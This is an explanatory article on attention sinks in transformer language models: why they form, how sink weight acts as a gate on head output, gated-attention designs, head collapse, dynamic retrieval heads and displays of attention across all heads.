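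The long residual vector needs a separate explanation, because it appeared only in models with at least three layers and depended on the training algorithm. With Adam, the usual algorithm for training transformers, the norm of the start marker's residual vector grew linearly with training time. With plain stochastic gradient descent, which takes small steps when the gradient is small, the sinks remained but the long residual vector disappeared.

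Guo and colleagues offer a possible reason why the start marker's residual vector grows so long. Lengthening the vector aligns it more closely with the direction that attracts attention, but each further increase helps less because the vector is rescaled before each block. The gradient therefore fades, but Adam adjusts for the size of recent gradients, so it can keep taking steps of constant size. The vector would then keep growing long after the extra length had stopped making much difference.

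### Tests on trained language models

Guo and colleagues tested the theory's predictions about large models on OLMo-7B. They ran their sentence about summer and winter through versions of the model saved at many points in training, up to step 449,000. In layer 24, the first token and the full stop together soon received between 90% and 100% of the attention and kept it. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, their value vectors shrank while the score on the first token rose. The norm of the first token's residual vector grew linearly throughout. Tests with 128 Wikipedia excerpts, each cut to eight tokens, gave similar results.

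Guo and colleagues also appended 128 random tokens to the sentence, one at a time, and recorded each one's scores for the earlier tokens. The scores for the two sink tokens varied far less than those for the other tokens, as the theory predicts for the end of training. The theory also predicts logarithmic growth. The score grew roughly logarithmically for part of the training, but they classify the result for language models as inconclusive.

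These results show that sinks and short value vectors develop together, but not that each causes the other. Showing that would require holding one fixed during training and seeing how the other develops. OLMo also differs from the small models. When Guo and colleagues trained a small model without a start marker, the first character did not become a sink, and triggers and punctuation seemed to become sinks instead. In OLMo, which also has no start marker, the first token is almost always a sink.

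*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that when models with the Pythia-410M architecture were trained, attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and late layers.

In Llama 2 7B, head 25 of layer 16 is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on GitHub code. Code activates it as the triggers activate the head in the small model. Guo and colleagues chose it because its behaviour is easy to describe. Head 28 in the same layer is more dormant on code than on Wikipedia text. Head 20 is dormant on some texts and active on others, with no visible difference between the two sources. Code therefore doesn't activate heads in general, and a label as broad as "code" or "prose" may not describe what activates a particular head.

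### Surplus attention and the "no-op"

Before the Bigram-Backcopy task was introduced, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that models put attention they don't need on particular tokens. If so, deleting the sink token should be harmful, because its weight would go to tokens with ordinary value vectors. In head A, for example, each token would then put all its weight on itself, and the norm of the head output would rise from at most 0.10 to 1. Ran-Milo (2026) reports in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that Xiao and colleagues found that performance collapsed when they removed sink tokens from the memory a model uses while generating long texts.

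Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) proposed the "no-op" account in *Quantizable Transformers*. The name comes from a computer instruction that does nothing. On this view, a head attends to the sink to leave the residual stream unchanged. This is close to the surplus account but makes the stronger prediction that the head's output should be almost zero. A head with surplus attention could still be active, because it may need only part of its attention weight to fetch something.

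Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) varied the training conditions in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. Guo and colleagues report that in these experiments, replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which sets each weight separately, prevented sinks in models of up to a billion parameters. Like the ReLU result, this supports the idea that the sum-to-1 rule causes sinks. How a model represents position seems to matter less, since Ran-Milo lists reports of sinks with several position schemes and even in models with no explicit position information.

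### Sinks as a brake on mixing

*Why Do LLMs Attend to the First Token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different problem, called oversmoothing. An attention head averages value vectors, and if many layers do this one after another, the vectors of different tokens can become so alike that the model can no longer tell them apart. Weight that goes to a sink does not mix ordinary tokens with one another, so sinks would slow oversmoothing. Sinks should then matter more in deeper models, where the mixing repeats more often.

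Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, tested whether there is any oversmoothing for sinks to slow down. In principle, a model could avoid oversmoothing without sinks, because the OV circuit and the residual stream can counteract the averaging. They replaced the heads' attention weights with uniform ones in four trained models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and the token vectors became significantly more similar. About half of the heads met a condition that, according to their theorem, means spreading attention more evenly makes tokens more similar. Few met the condition for the opposite effect.

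But a head can also avoid mixing by letting each token attend only to itself, which shows up as a bright diagonal on the attention map. So oversmoothing alone can't explain why sinks are much more common than diagonals. Súkeník and colleagues found that heads with at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal made up 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium, 9.5% in Gemma 7B and only 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B.

They propose that sinks are more common than diagonals because sinks incur a smaller penalty in training, which usually penalises large matrix entries. A sink requires the QK circuit only to match every token with one particular token, whereas a diagonal requires it to match each token with itself and no other. In a simple case with $T$ mutually orthogonal tokens after the start marker, the penalty is proportional to $\sqrt{T+1}$ for a sink and to $T+1$ for a diagonal. With 1,023 tokens, that is a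 ratio of 32 to 1,024. When they trained single-layer models on a copying task with realistic position vectors, doubling the length of texts beyond 100 tokens increased the penalty by roughly 6% for a sink and over 90% for a diagonal.

A diagonal pattern is sometimes better than a sink, because the head still writes something into the residual stream that later layers may be able to use. Such a head moves no information between tokens but counts as active under Guo and colleagues' definition. If the update is unwanted, only attending to the sink avoids it.

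In Llama 3.1 8B, the 0.6% of heads with a strong diagonal make up more than a tenth of the heads that are not sinks, so more than nine in ten heads are sinks. The researchers count a head as a sink if it puts at least 40% of its attention on the first token. But Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero only about 11% of the heads in the instruction-tuned version without losing more than 1% in accuracy. A head that puts 40% of its attention on a sink still has 60% left for other tokens, so most sink heads are not dormant.

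### Proofs that softmax heads need a sink

The experiments of Guo and colleagues show that sinks form, but a model might have had other ways to silence a head. Ran-Milo proved that a sink is the only way for one task. In this task, the tokens' content is random. At a trigger token, a head must write the average of all tokens so far, excluding the start marker, and at every other token it must write zero.

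If the head gave a sizeable share of its weight to an ordinary token at a position where it should write zero, that token's value vector would have to be close to zero, because the proof shows that the contributions of several tokens can't reliably cancel. But the head needs that same value vector to compute the average when the trigger comes, and a near-zero vector carries no information about the token. The start marker is the only token without this conflict, because it is not part of the average. Any single-layer softmax model with a small enough error must therefore put nearly all its weight on the start marker at every token except the trigger.

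For models with several layers, the guarantee is much weaker, because it requires a sink only in at least one layer and at one or more positions. When Ran-Milo trained a model with four layers of four heads, one head solved its part of the task with almost no weight on the start marker, while others developed strong sinks. Ran-Milo also proved that ReLU attention can solve the task perfectly with no sink, and confirmed this by training models.

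Súkeník and colleagues extended the argument to a wider range of copying tasks. Ran-Milo's proof assumes that any two tokens that can occur in a text can also occur right after the start marker, and they object that real texts may not satisfy this. Their own proof relies instead on conditions on the geometry of the token vectors. One such condition is that all the vectors point to the same side of some plane, so no weighted average of them can be zero. They checked the geometry in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B. In the middle layers, the vectors of all the other tokens pointed away from the start marker's, or at least were not on the same side. Their proof also simplifies by treating a single head and assuming that the start marker's value vector is zero.

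Both proofs show only that a softmax head needs a sink if it has to write nothing at some tokens and copy useful information at others. They don't explain why trained models contain so many such heads, though the need to limit mixing could be part of the reason.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, approached the question from the value vector. If every token in some group gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, and the head outputs there have norm at most $\delta$, then the norm of the sink's value vector $v_s$ satisfies

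$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the norm of the longest value vector. With 95% of the attention on the sink, outputs no longer than 0.1 and value vectors no longer than 1, the sink's value vector can have a norm of at most 0.16. So if a head with a strong sink writes almost nothing, the sink's value vector has to be short.

They also tested the no-op account directly, though in vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words. At sinks with short value vectors, setting the value vector to zero had little effect on the model's final representation of the image. Giving the sink an ordinary value vector, or blocking attention to it, disrupted that representation. Vision transformers form sinks even though they have no causal mask, so sinks don't depend on one.

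### Where the accounts conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions. Guo and colleagues found perfect solutions without a large sink, but their Bigram-Backcopy analysis makes the simplifying assumption that the character counts $M_k$ are always the same. The start marker's value vector can then learn to cancel the other characters' unwanted contribution exactly. Ran-Milo proved that a sink is unavoidable in a task where the content changes from one text to the next. No fixed vector can cancel the unwanted contribution there. Real texts are more like Ran-Milo's task, which makes a large sink more likely.

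Studies disagree about the role of the long residual vector. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama 2 7B the norm of the first token's vector jumps at the same layer where the sink appears, and concluded that the large norm is a critical precursor to the sink. An experiment by Guo and colleagues supports this. Zeroing the first layer of a small model removed both the long residual vector and the sink in the next attention layer, although it also removed everything else that layer contributes.

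Two of their other results show that sinks don't require a long vector. Small models trained with stochastic gradient descent had sinks without one, and many heads in layer 0 of Llama-3.1-8B already attend mostly to the start marker, before the model has lengthened that marker's vector. The long vector probably strengthens sinks in later layers of some models without being their general cause.

The no-op account and the mixing account are harder to tell apart because they fit much of the same evidence. Both predict that sinks should disappear when weights no longer have to sum to 1, since a head could then give every token zero weight, and so output nothing and avoid mixing. Ran-Milo also describes a head that Barbero and colleagues found in Gemma 7B, which responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker, behaviour that fits either account.

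The no-op account better explains when a particular head, such as the Llama 2 head that is active on code, is dormant. A general need to limit mixing would not by itself predict which texts silence which heads, but it might explain why a model has so many heads that are silent most of the time. Both accounts could be right, but no experiment described here measures how much each contributes.

Neither account covers sinks with long value vectors. A head that attends to such a sink writes nearly the same vector to many tokens, as head B did. Fesser and colleagues found these sinks mainly in the deeper layers of vision transformers.

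Even if sinks serve the same purpose everywhere, models can produce them in different ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced how the sink arises in models built like GPT-2, which add a learned constant to each query and a position vector to each token. None of the components involved is necessary for a sink, because each is absent from some other model that still has sinks. A method that removes the sink from one trained model may therefore fail on another.

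## How heads are gated and which stay active

A head with nearly all its weight on a sink still produces some output from the remaining weight, but that output is much smaller. The sink weight therefore works as a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that scales the head's output, as Fu and colleagues showed. Some newer models have a purpose-built gate instead, and their attention maps look quite different.

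### The sink weight as a gate

Take the formula for the head output and separate the first token from the others:

$$z_i = a_{i1}v_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{i} a_{ij}v_j$$

If $v_1$ is close to zero, the first term drops out. The remaining weights add up to $1-a_{i1}$. Dividing each of them by that total gives renormalised weights $\tilde a_{ij} = a_{ij}/(1-a_{i1})$, which sum to 1. Putting the total back in front of the sum leaves the result unchanged:

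$$z_i \approx (1-a_{i1})\sum_{j=2}^{i} \tilde a_{ij}v_j$$

So the head output is an ordinary average over the other tokens, multiplied by the gate $g_i = 1-a_{i1}$.

Suppose a token gives 0.90 of its attention to the sink and 0.06 and 0.04 to two other tokens. The gate is 0.10 and the renormalised weights are 0.6 and 0.4. If the two value vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the head output is (0.06, 0.04), which is 0.10 times (0.6, 0.4).

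The formula also shows why deleting a sink token can do more damage than deleting a head that attends to it. In the example, deleting the head changes its output from (0.06, 0.04) to (0, 0). Deleting the sink token opens the gate fully, which changes the output much more, to (0.6, 0.4).

Fu and colleagues also rewrite the gate as a sigmoid, an S-shaped function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

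$$g_i = \sigma(L_i - s_{i1}), \qquad L_i = \ln\sum_{j=2}^{i} e^{s_{ij}}$$

The gate is half open when the sink's score $s_{i1}$ equals $L_i$, which combines the scores of all other tokens. It tends to open as the text gets longer. If the sink has a score of 6.8 and every other token has a score of 0, the gate is 0.10 with 100 other tokens and 0.53 with 1,000. In real models, Sok and colleagues found that the heads with the strongest sinks lose sink weight most slowly as the text grows, so their gates stay comparatively closed.

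The approximation is least reliable when the gate is nearly closed, because the term it ignores then has the largest weight. In head A from the earlier comparison, the ignored part has a norm of 0.048 and the gated part a norm of 0.05. Both are tiny, but the formula omits a term about as large as the one it includes.

The earlier result that zeroing the first token's value vector hardly changes performance also needs a qualification. Fu and colleagues zeroed it either in all heads or only in heads that give that token more than 0.75 of their attention on average:

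| Model | Heads with a zeroed first value vector | Average of nine tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 70.36 | 75.42 |
| | All | 64.10 | 50.27 |
| | Strong sinks only | 70.38 | 75.46 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 66.91 | 79.05 |
| | All | 65.90 | 74.67 |
| | Strong sinks only | 67.09 | 79.05 |

Zeroing all heads lowers the MMLU score by 25 points, which is too large a loss to call negligible, as they do. The claim that models make little use of the first token's value vector therefore holds for heads with strong sinks, but other heads, at least in Qwen3-8B, seem to get useful information from it. For those other heads, $1-a_{i1}$ is a poor estimate of the gate.

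### Three designs and their attention maps

Standard attention needs a real token to serve as the sink. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models don't. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned bias in the denominator of the softmax, which lets it pay no attention to any token. With $b$ for this bias, the attention weights are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}}$$

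The bias $b$ takes up attention weight like a sink token but has no value vector, so the gating formula is exact here. The gate is the sum of the attention weights in the row, and this sum can now be less than 1. The bias is the same for every token, but the gate varies because the scores vary.

Qwen3-Next, a model from Alibaba, uses an explicit gate. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, describe the method. The head first computes its attention weights and output as usual, and the model then multiplies the output by a gate that depends on the attending token's residual stream vector:

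$$z_i' = \sigma(x_i w)\, z_i$$

Here $w$ is the head's own learned vector. A finer version has a separate gate for every entry of the head's output. Fu and colleagues draw Qwen3-Next with one gate per head, but elsewhere they describe its gates as element-wise and average them to get one number per head.

All three designs can produce the same output from very different maps. In the following comparison, the start marker's weight is rounded to zero in the two newer designs:

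| Design | Start marker | Token 2 | Token 3 | Where the gate of 0.10 appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | As 1 minus the first column |
| Learned sink | 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 | As the sum of the row |
| Explicit gate | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Not on the map |

On a colour scale from 0 to 1, the standard head's map has a bright first column, and the learned-sink head's map has a nearly dark row. The explicit-gate head looks active, although the model discards 90% of its output. If a tool rescales every row so that its largest weight has full brightness, the learned-sink and explicit-gate maps look identical.

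A display can correct for this. If the model has a learned sink, the display can add a column for the missing weight. If each head has one explicit gate, the display can multiply each row by its gate, which turns 0.6 and 0.4 back into 0.06 and 0.04. If every entry has its own gate, no single multiplier is exact, and the norm of the gated output is a better guide.

A tool can make these corrections only if it reads the right data from the model. It can recover a learned sink's missing weight from the attention arrays that the Hugging Face library supplies, if nothing has rescaled the rows. But an explicit gate acts after the softmax, so these arrays don't include its values, and a tool has to collect them separately. Vig's 2019 display follows the calculation only as far as the softmax, so it would not show the gate.

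Every second layer in GPT-OSS uses a window of 128 tokens, so the attention maps for those layers show no attention to the first token from tokens beyond the window. A learned sink doesn't always remove the bright first column. Fu and colleagues report that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has a learned sink.

### What happens to sinks when models have a gate

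Qiu and colleagues trained more than 30 variants of two models, with 1.7 and 15 billion parameters. In the 15-billion-parameter model without a gate, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average. Different gates reduced this by very different amounts:

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One per entry of the head output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
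| One per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| One per entry, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| One per entry, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

Sinks nearly vanished only when each head had its own gate that depended on the attending token and could close. A gate that could never fall below 0.5 left the sink almost intact. This is good evidence that sinks serve to switch heads off, but it doesn't distinguish the no-op account from the mixing account, because a closed gate also prevents mixing.

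The table also provides evidence in the dispute about long residual vectors. A gate on the value vectors reduced the largest entries in the residual stream from an average of 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received nearly 30% of the attention. Attention sinks can therefore occur without those extreme values.

The low average gate values are the important result for anyone looking at attention maps. The most effective gate lets through less than an eighth of the signal on average, but the first column of the map is almost dark. Someone who judged dormancy by that column would wrongly conclude that dormancy had disappeared.

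Sok and colleagues warn that their first-token score would be uniformly low in a model with a learned sink, and they leave open whether the redundancy would disappear or move to that sink. Fu and colleagues found that gates vary widely across the heads of GPT-OSS, which suggests that much of the redundancy moves to the sink.

Gates also seem to help with long texts. Qiu and colleagues extended the context of two versions of a model, one with gates and one without, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and tested them on RULER, a long-context benchmark. At 128,000 tokens, the version with gates scored 58.82 and the version without scored 31.65. Before the extension, their scores at 32,000 tokens were almost equal (79.77 with gates and 79.50 without).

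Fu and colleagues suggest that a first-token sink restricts how heads can match queries to keys. Most queries must stay close to the sink's key, and the other keys must stay away from it, which leaves less room to distinguish among ordinary tokens. They base this on two-dimensional projections of queries and keys, which discard most of the dimensions, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

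### A few heads do most of the work

Fu and colleagues compare an attention layer to a mixture of experts, a design in which a router selects a few of many feedforward blocks for each token (4 of 128 in the larger GPT-OSS model, for example). The heads correspond to the experts and the gates to the router. The comparison is inexact because a model runs only the blocks its router selects, whereas it computes a head's output before the gate scales it down.

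To measure how much each head contributes, they average its gate over a set $T$ of tokens:

$$\mathrm{Imp}_h = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} g_t^h$$

In a standard model, a head's importance score is 1 minus the average attention weight on the first token, so it has the same problems as the first-token score. For example, a head that uses the second token as its sink would appear highly active.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge part of this and propose a more general gate that subtracts the weights of all sink-like tokens, which one could identify by their high attention weights and short value vectors. Even models with explicit gates may develop additional sinks of this kind.

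They calculated the scores on 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K for models of the GPT-OSS, Llama and Qwen families. In every model, a small subset of heads had high scores while many others had very low ones. The difference was larger in bigger models. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested models with up to 14.8 billion parameters and also found that scale had little effect on attention behaviour until models became large.

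Fu and colleagues call this pattern head collapse, after the expert collapse in which a mixture of experts relies on the same few blocks. To measure it, they divide the standard deviation of the importance scores in each layer by their mean, which gives the coefficient of variation, and average this over all layers. A layer of four heads with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has a coefficient of 1.15. If all four scores were 0.3, the coefficient would be 0.

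They trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters in all three designs to follow the imbalance during training. It grew early and then levelled off. With explicit gates it rose sharply at the start, while with standard attention and learned sinks it built up gradually.

Fu and colleagues hypothesise that heads can specialise only once a working gate exists. An explicit gate exists from the first training step. A learned sink has no value vector to suppress, but attention must first shift onto it. Standard attention must develop both a sink and a short value vector. Heads that are already dominant then receive larger updates and become more dominant. The order of events in training fits this hypothesis, but the curves alone can't establish the cause.

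### Balancing the heads

If collapse wastes capacity, forcing the heads to share the work should improve the model. Fu and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\sum_l N_h\,\mathrm{CV}_l^2$$

Here $\mathrm{CV}_l$ is the coefficient of variation in layer $l$, $N_h$ is the number of heads in the layer and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gains in average accuracy over ten benchmarks, in percentage points, were modest:

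| Design | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | +1.28 | +0.76 | +1.37 |
| Learned sink | +0.80 | +0.48 | +0.15 |
| Explicit gate | +0.92 | +1.29 | +1.40 |

All nine gains are positive, and the models also predicted held-out text better in all nine cases, so the effect is probably real. Some individual benchmark scores rose and others fell. For example, the 2-billion-parameter model with a learned sink lost 2.4 points on a reading test.

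The same penalty backfired when the researchers used it to fine-tune existing models. The dominant heads kept their high scores and nearly all the other heads rose to match them, so the scores became equal only because nearly every gate was open. The researchers then applied the penalty to all but the most active heads in each layer. Compared with fine-tuning without the penalty, this raised Qwen3-8B's average from 74.31 to 76.01 on reasoning tasks and from 50.67 to 55.38 on long texts. Llama-3.1-8B also improved on both averages, although its score on one long-text task fell from 46.34 to 41.82.

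The failed attempt shows a weakness of the score. A gate's value indicates how much of a head's output gets through, but an open gate can let through useless output. The better benchmark results are therefore stronger evidence than the more even scores.

These findings are compatible with those of Qiu and colleagues, whose best models had gates that were mostly closed. The penalty applies to averages over many tokens, so a model can keep most gates closed at any one token and still use all its heads. For example, if every head is open at a different tenth of the tokens, all the averages are equal and low, and the penalty is zero.

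### Are the active heads always the same?

The idea that transformers have more heads than they need goes back to research on machine translation. According to Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, Voita and colleagues and Michel and colleagues both showed in 2019 that permanently removing heads caused only minor losses. Voita and colleagues selected the heads with stochastic gates, which switch on and off at random during training, while Michel and colleagues gave each head an importance score. Both methods choose one set of heads to remove for all texts. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues instead chose heads separately for each input, and could zero 12% of them on average.

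A fixed selection of heads can work well for a narrower purpose, such as saving memory. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and this store grows with the text. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the full store only for "retrieval heads", which need access to the whole text. For the other heads, called "streaming heads", it keeps only the keys and values of the sink tokens and the most recent tokens.

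To find the retrieval heads, they mixed two versions of each head's output:

$$\alpha\cdot\text{full attention} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{streaming attention}$$

The model had to repeat ten random 32-word sequences hidden in a long text. Training adjusted only the values of $\alpha$, with one penalty for changing the model's final vectors and another for large values of $\alpha$. Heads whose $\alpha$ ended above a threshold kept full access.

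On a test that hides a piece of information in a long document, a model with separate keys and values for each head needed full access to the document for only 25% of its heads, compared with 50% for a model whose heads share keys and values. Sharing may explain the higher figure, because the shared keys and values must all be kept if any head using them needs distant text.

The factor $\alpha$ in this work controls how far back a head can attend, whereas the gates discussed above control how much it writes. A streaming head can still write long vectors based on the last few hundred tokens, so the work doesn't show that only a fixed subset of heads contributes to generation, although Fu and colleagues cite it as evidence for that claim.

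They also cite Sok and colleagues' pruning results as evidence that dormant heads contribute very little to any task. But Sok and colleagues used MMLU to choose which heads to remove, and the damage varied greatly between tasks. With an eighth of its heads removed, Qwen3-4B kept nearly all of its multiple-choice accuracy, but its score on a programming test fell from 0.750 to 0.543. With the same share removed, Llama-3.1-8B kept its score on questions about scientific papers, but its score on summarising government reports fell from 0.302 to 0.237. Heads that seem unnecessary for exam questions are evidently active on some other tasks, like the Llama 2 head that is dormant on prose and active on code.

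### Retrieval heads from one token to the next

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) describes retrieval heads as a small set of heads that a model acquires in its original training and that later versions of the model reuse. The paper calls them dynamic because different contexts activate different heads in the set.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, tracked retrieval heads through each step of generation. They hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model to reproduce that sentence. They counted a head as active at a step if the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and matched the token the model generated next.

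| Model | Active heads per step | Active at least once | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 | 1,024 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 | 672 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 | 1,152 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.2 | 172 | 1,600 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 | 768 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads active at one step had an intersection over union of only 0.28 with those active at the next. The active heads' overlap with a fixed list of the 20 heads that retrieve most often was 0.35. This overlap fell to 0.12 when Lin and colleagues extended the list to 100 heads. They took the drop as a sign that even a long fixed list misses most of the active heads.

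About 95% of the active heads at a typical step were in fact on the longer list of 100. If 13 heads are active and all of them are on that list, the intersection over union is still only 0.13, because the other 87 listed heads count against it. The exact figure of 0.1236 requires an average of at least 12.4 shared heads. The heads outside the list, at least 138 of the 238, were active only rarely.

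A short fixed list misses heads that matter at particular steps. At each step, Lin and colleagues first ran the model normally to find the active heads, then masked those heads and ran the step again. Retrieval failed in almost every case. Masking the same average number of heads from the top of the fixed list did much less damage, and so did masking random heads. As they masked more active heads, some heads from the top 20 became active in their place, but accuracy still fell from 1 to 0 once they had masked 20.

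The all-or-nothing score probably exaggerates how quickly heads switch on and off. A head that gives 0.45 of its attention to the sink and 0.44 to the right token counts as inactive, although its gate is more than half open. A tiny shift in the weights would make it count as active.

On the whole, the evidence suggests that the pool of heads is fairly stable, at least for retrieval, and that a different selection from it is active at each token. Average gate values mostly show which heads are in the pool, not which are active at each token. In the 2-billion-parameter models that Fu and colleagues trained without the penalty, the average gates had nearly the same pattern on different datasets. A head that opens at one token in twenty would have an average gate of about 0.05 on every dataset, even if the model depends on it at those tokens.

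To show this, a display needs the gate at each token, which takes far less data than the full attention maps. For 1,000 tokens, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B have about a million gate values and 512 million attention weights. Fu and colleagues also found a way to calculate the gates using fast implementations of attention. These can return the logarithm of the summed exponentials for each token, and in a standard model the gate can be calculated from that number and the first token's score.

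## Displays of all heads at once

Gate values are only one of the things that a display can show for a whole model at once. The main designs differ in what a single mark on the screen stands for, and so in what they lose:

| Design | One mark stands for | Text covered | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of small attention maps | One attention weight | One prompt | Value vectors, and fine detail on long texts |
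| Grid of scores | One head | One prompt or a corpus | Everything about the head except one number |
| Grid of scatter plots | The query or key of one token | A few hundred sentences | Value vectors, and most dimensions of queries and keys |
| Scatter plot of heads | One head | A corpus | Differences between texts and between tokens |
| Map of similar heads | One head | Many prompts, several models | Value vectors, and differences between prompts |
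| Graph of one prediction | A link between two tokens, or a block | One prediction on one prompt | Everything below a threshold |

### Grids of small attention maps

BertViz, which Vig presented in 2019, has a "model view" that arranges thumbnails of all the attention maps in a table, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. In each thumbnail, lines join the attending tokens on the left to the tokens they attend to on the right. Clicking a thumbnail enlarges it and shows the tokens.

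At this size the tokens are unreadable, but the shape of each attention pattern is still visible. Vig's example is paraphrase detection, in which BERT decides whether two sentences have the same meaning. Heads that link words in one sentence to words in the other produce a cross-hatch pattern, which makes head 0 in layer 3 stand out. Finding it by opening one map after another would be slow, since BERT-Base has 144 heads and BERT-Large has 384.

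The design was already short of space in 2019. Vig's published picture of the model view leaves out eight of the twelve layers and half of the heads in the rest, so it shows 24 maps out of 144. According to its documentation, *BertViz* is meant for shorter inputs and may run slowly on long texts or large models. Users can restrict the view to certain layers and heads, but they have to know in advance which ones are worth seeing.

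Plotting in three dimensions saves some space. *GPT-2's Attention Weights, Visualized* (Parhar, 2025) has one three-dimensional plot for each of the twelve layers of GPT-2 small, with the heads stacked along the vertical axis and the tokens along the other two. Hovering over a point shows the exact weight. Stacking makes heads in the same layer easy to compare, but some points will hide others, and the user has to rotate the plot to see the hidden ones.

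Both tools display one prompt at a time. A head that looks dormant in such a grid may be dormant on nearly all texts, or the prompt may contain nothing that head responds to.

### One number per head

Replacing each head's attention map with a single coloured cell lets all the heads fit on one screen. Even the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with 126 layers of 128 heads, would fit on a 4K monitor with cells about 17 pixels high. The colour can represent any score, such as the average output norm, the gate or the effect of ablation. Different scores pick out quite different heads, so the grid is hard to interpret unless it is labelled with the score used.

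*RECAP* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, scores heads on how much they contribute when a model returns its attention to the image. It takes the moments when this return is strongest and calculates each head's share of that attention. In every model it tested, the ten highest-scoring heads accounted for at least 53% of the total, although they made up at most 4% of all heads. They were concentrated in the middle third of the layers, a pattern that is easier to see in a grid than in a ranked list.

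The study also tested whether the bright cells mark heads that matter. It trained linear classifiers to predict from the outputs of the top ten heads whether the next 20 tokens would be correct. These reached an AUC of at least 0.66 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), compared with at most 0.55 for ten random heads, a real but modest difference. A dark cell is even less informative, because the head could be doing something unrelated to the image. And since the score is a share, a bright cell could represent a large part of a small total.

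The rows of the grid follow the order in which the model runs its layers, but the order of the columns is mostly arbitrary because an attention block adds the results of its heads. A bright vertical stripe across several layers therefore does not show that those heads are related. In models where groups of heads share keys and values, neighbouring cells in a row may belong to the same group, but the groups could still appear in any order.

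An interactive grid can also let users choose which heads to examine. Mantis' *Attention Spectrometer*, part of a program for exploring collections of documents, takes a question and one document and colours each head's cell by how much attention the head sends from the question to the document. Users click on cells to select heads, and the program adds up those heads' attention and displays it on the text. If the program can't reach the model, it fills the grid with synthetic data and marks the header "synthetic". Users need to check for that label because the coloured cells alone don't make it obvious that the data is invented.

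### Queries and keys from many sentences

Attention weights exist only for pairs of tokens in the same text, so maps from different texts are hard to combine. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by plotting the queries and keys from which a head computes its weights. It projects these vectors from many sentences together into two or three dimensions. The result is a joint embedding, a scatter plot for each head in which every token appears twice, once as a query (green by default) and once as a key (pink). Ideally, each query lies close to the keys with which it has high scores.

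But a head's scores depend on dot products, and a large dot product doesn't always mean a small distance. In some heads, the queries and keys form two clouds that are far apart. Yeh and colleagues therefore adjust the vectors in two ways before projecting them, leaving all attention weights unchanged.

One adjustment moves all the keys by the same vector $v$, chosen so that the keys and queries have the same average position. For any query $q$,

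$$q\cdot(k_j+v) = q\cdot k_j + q\cdot v$$

The extra term $q\cdot v$ is the same for every key, and adding a constant to all the scores in a row doesn't change the softmax output. In the toy head for "the cat sat", the average query is (1.33, 0.67) and the average key is (1, 0.33), so $v$ is (0.33, 0.33). The dot products for "sat" change from 1, 4 and 2 to 2, 5 and 3, but the attention weights are still 0.088, 0.734 and 0.178.

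The other adjustment multiplies all queries by a number $c$ and divides all keys by it, which leaves their dot products unchanged. In GPT-2, the norm of the keys exceeds that of the queries by 4.59 on average, so without rescaling the queries can form a tiny cluster inside a loose cloud of keys. Yeh and colleagues choose the $c$ that makes distances match dot products as closely as possible, giving more weight to pairs that are close together.

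They then measured the rank correlation between the distance and the dot product, where −1 would mean that closer pairs always have higher dot products. The average was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2 on sentences from Wikipedia, and −0.873 and −0.884 for two vision transformers on photographs. These figures seem to be for the 64-dimensional vectors, so they don't include the distortion from projecting the vectors onto two dimensions.

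All four models have 12 layers of 12 heads, and the main view is a 12-by-12 grid with one scatter plot per head. For the language models, each plot contains about 10,000 points from 200 sentences. Preparing one dataset took around three hours on a data-centre GPU.

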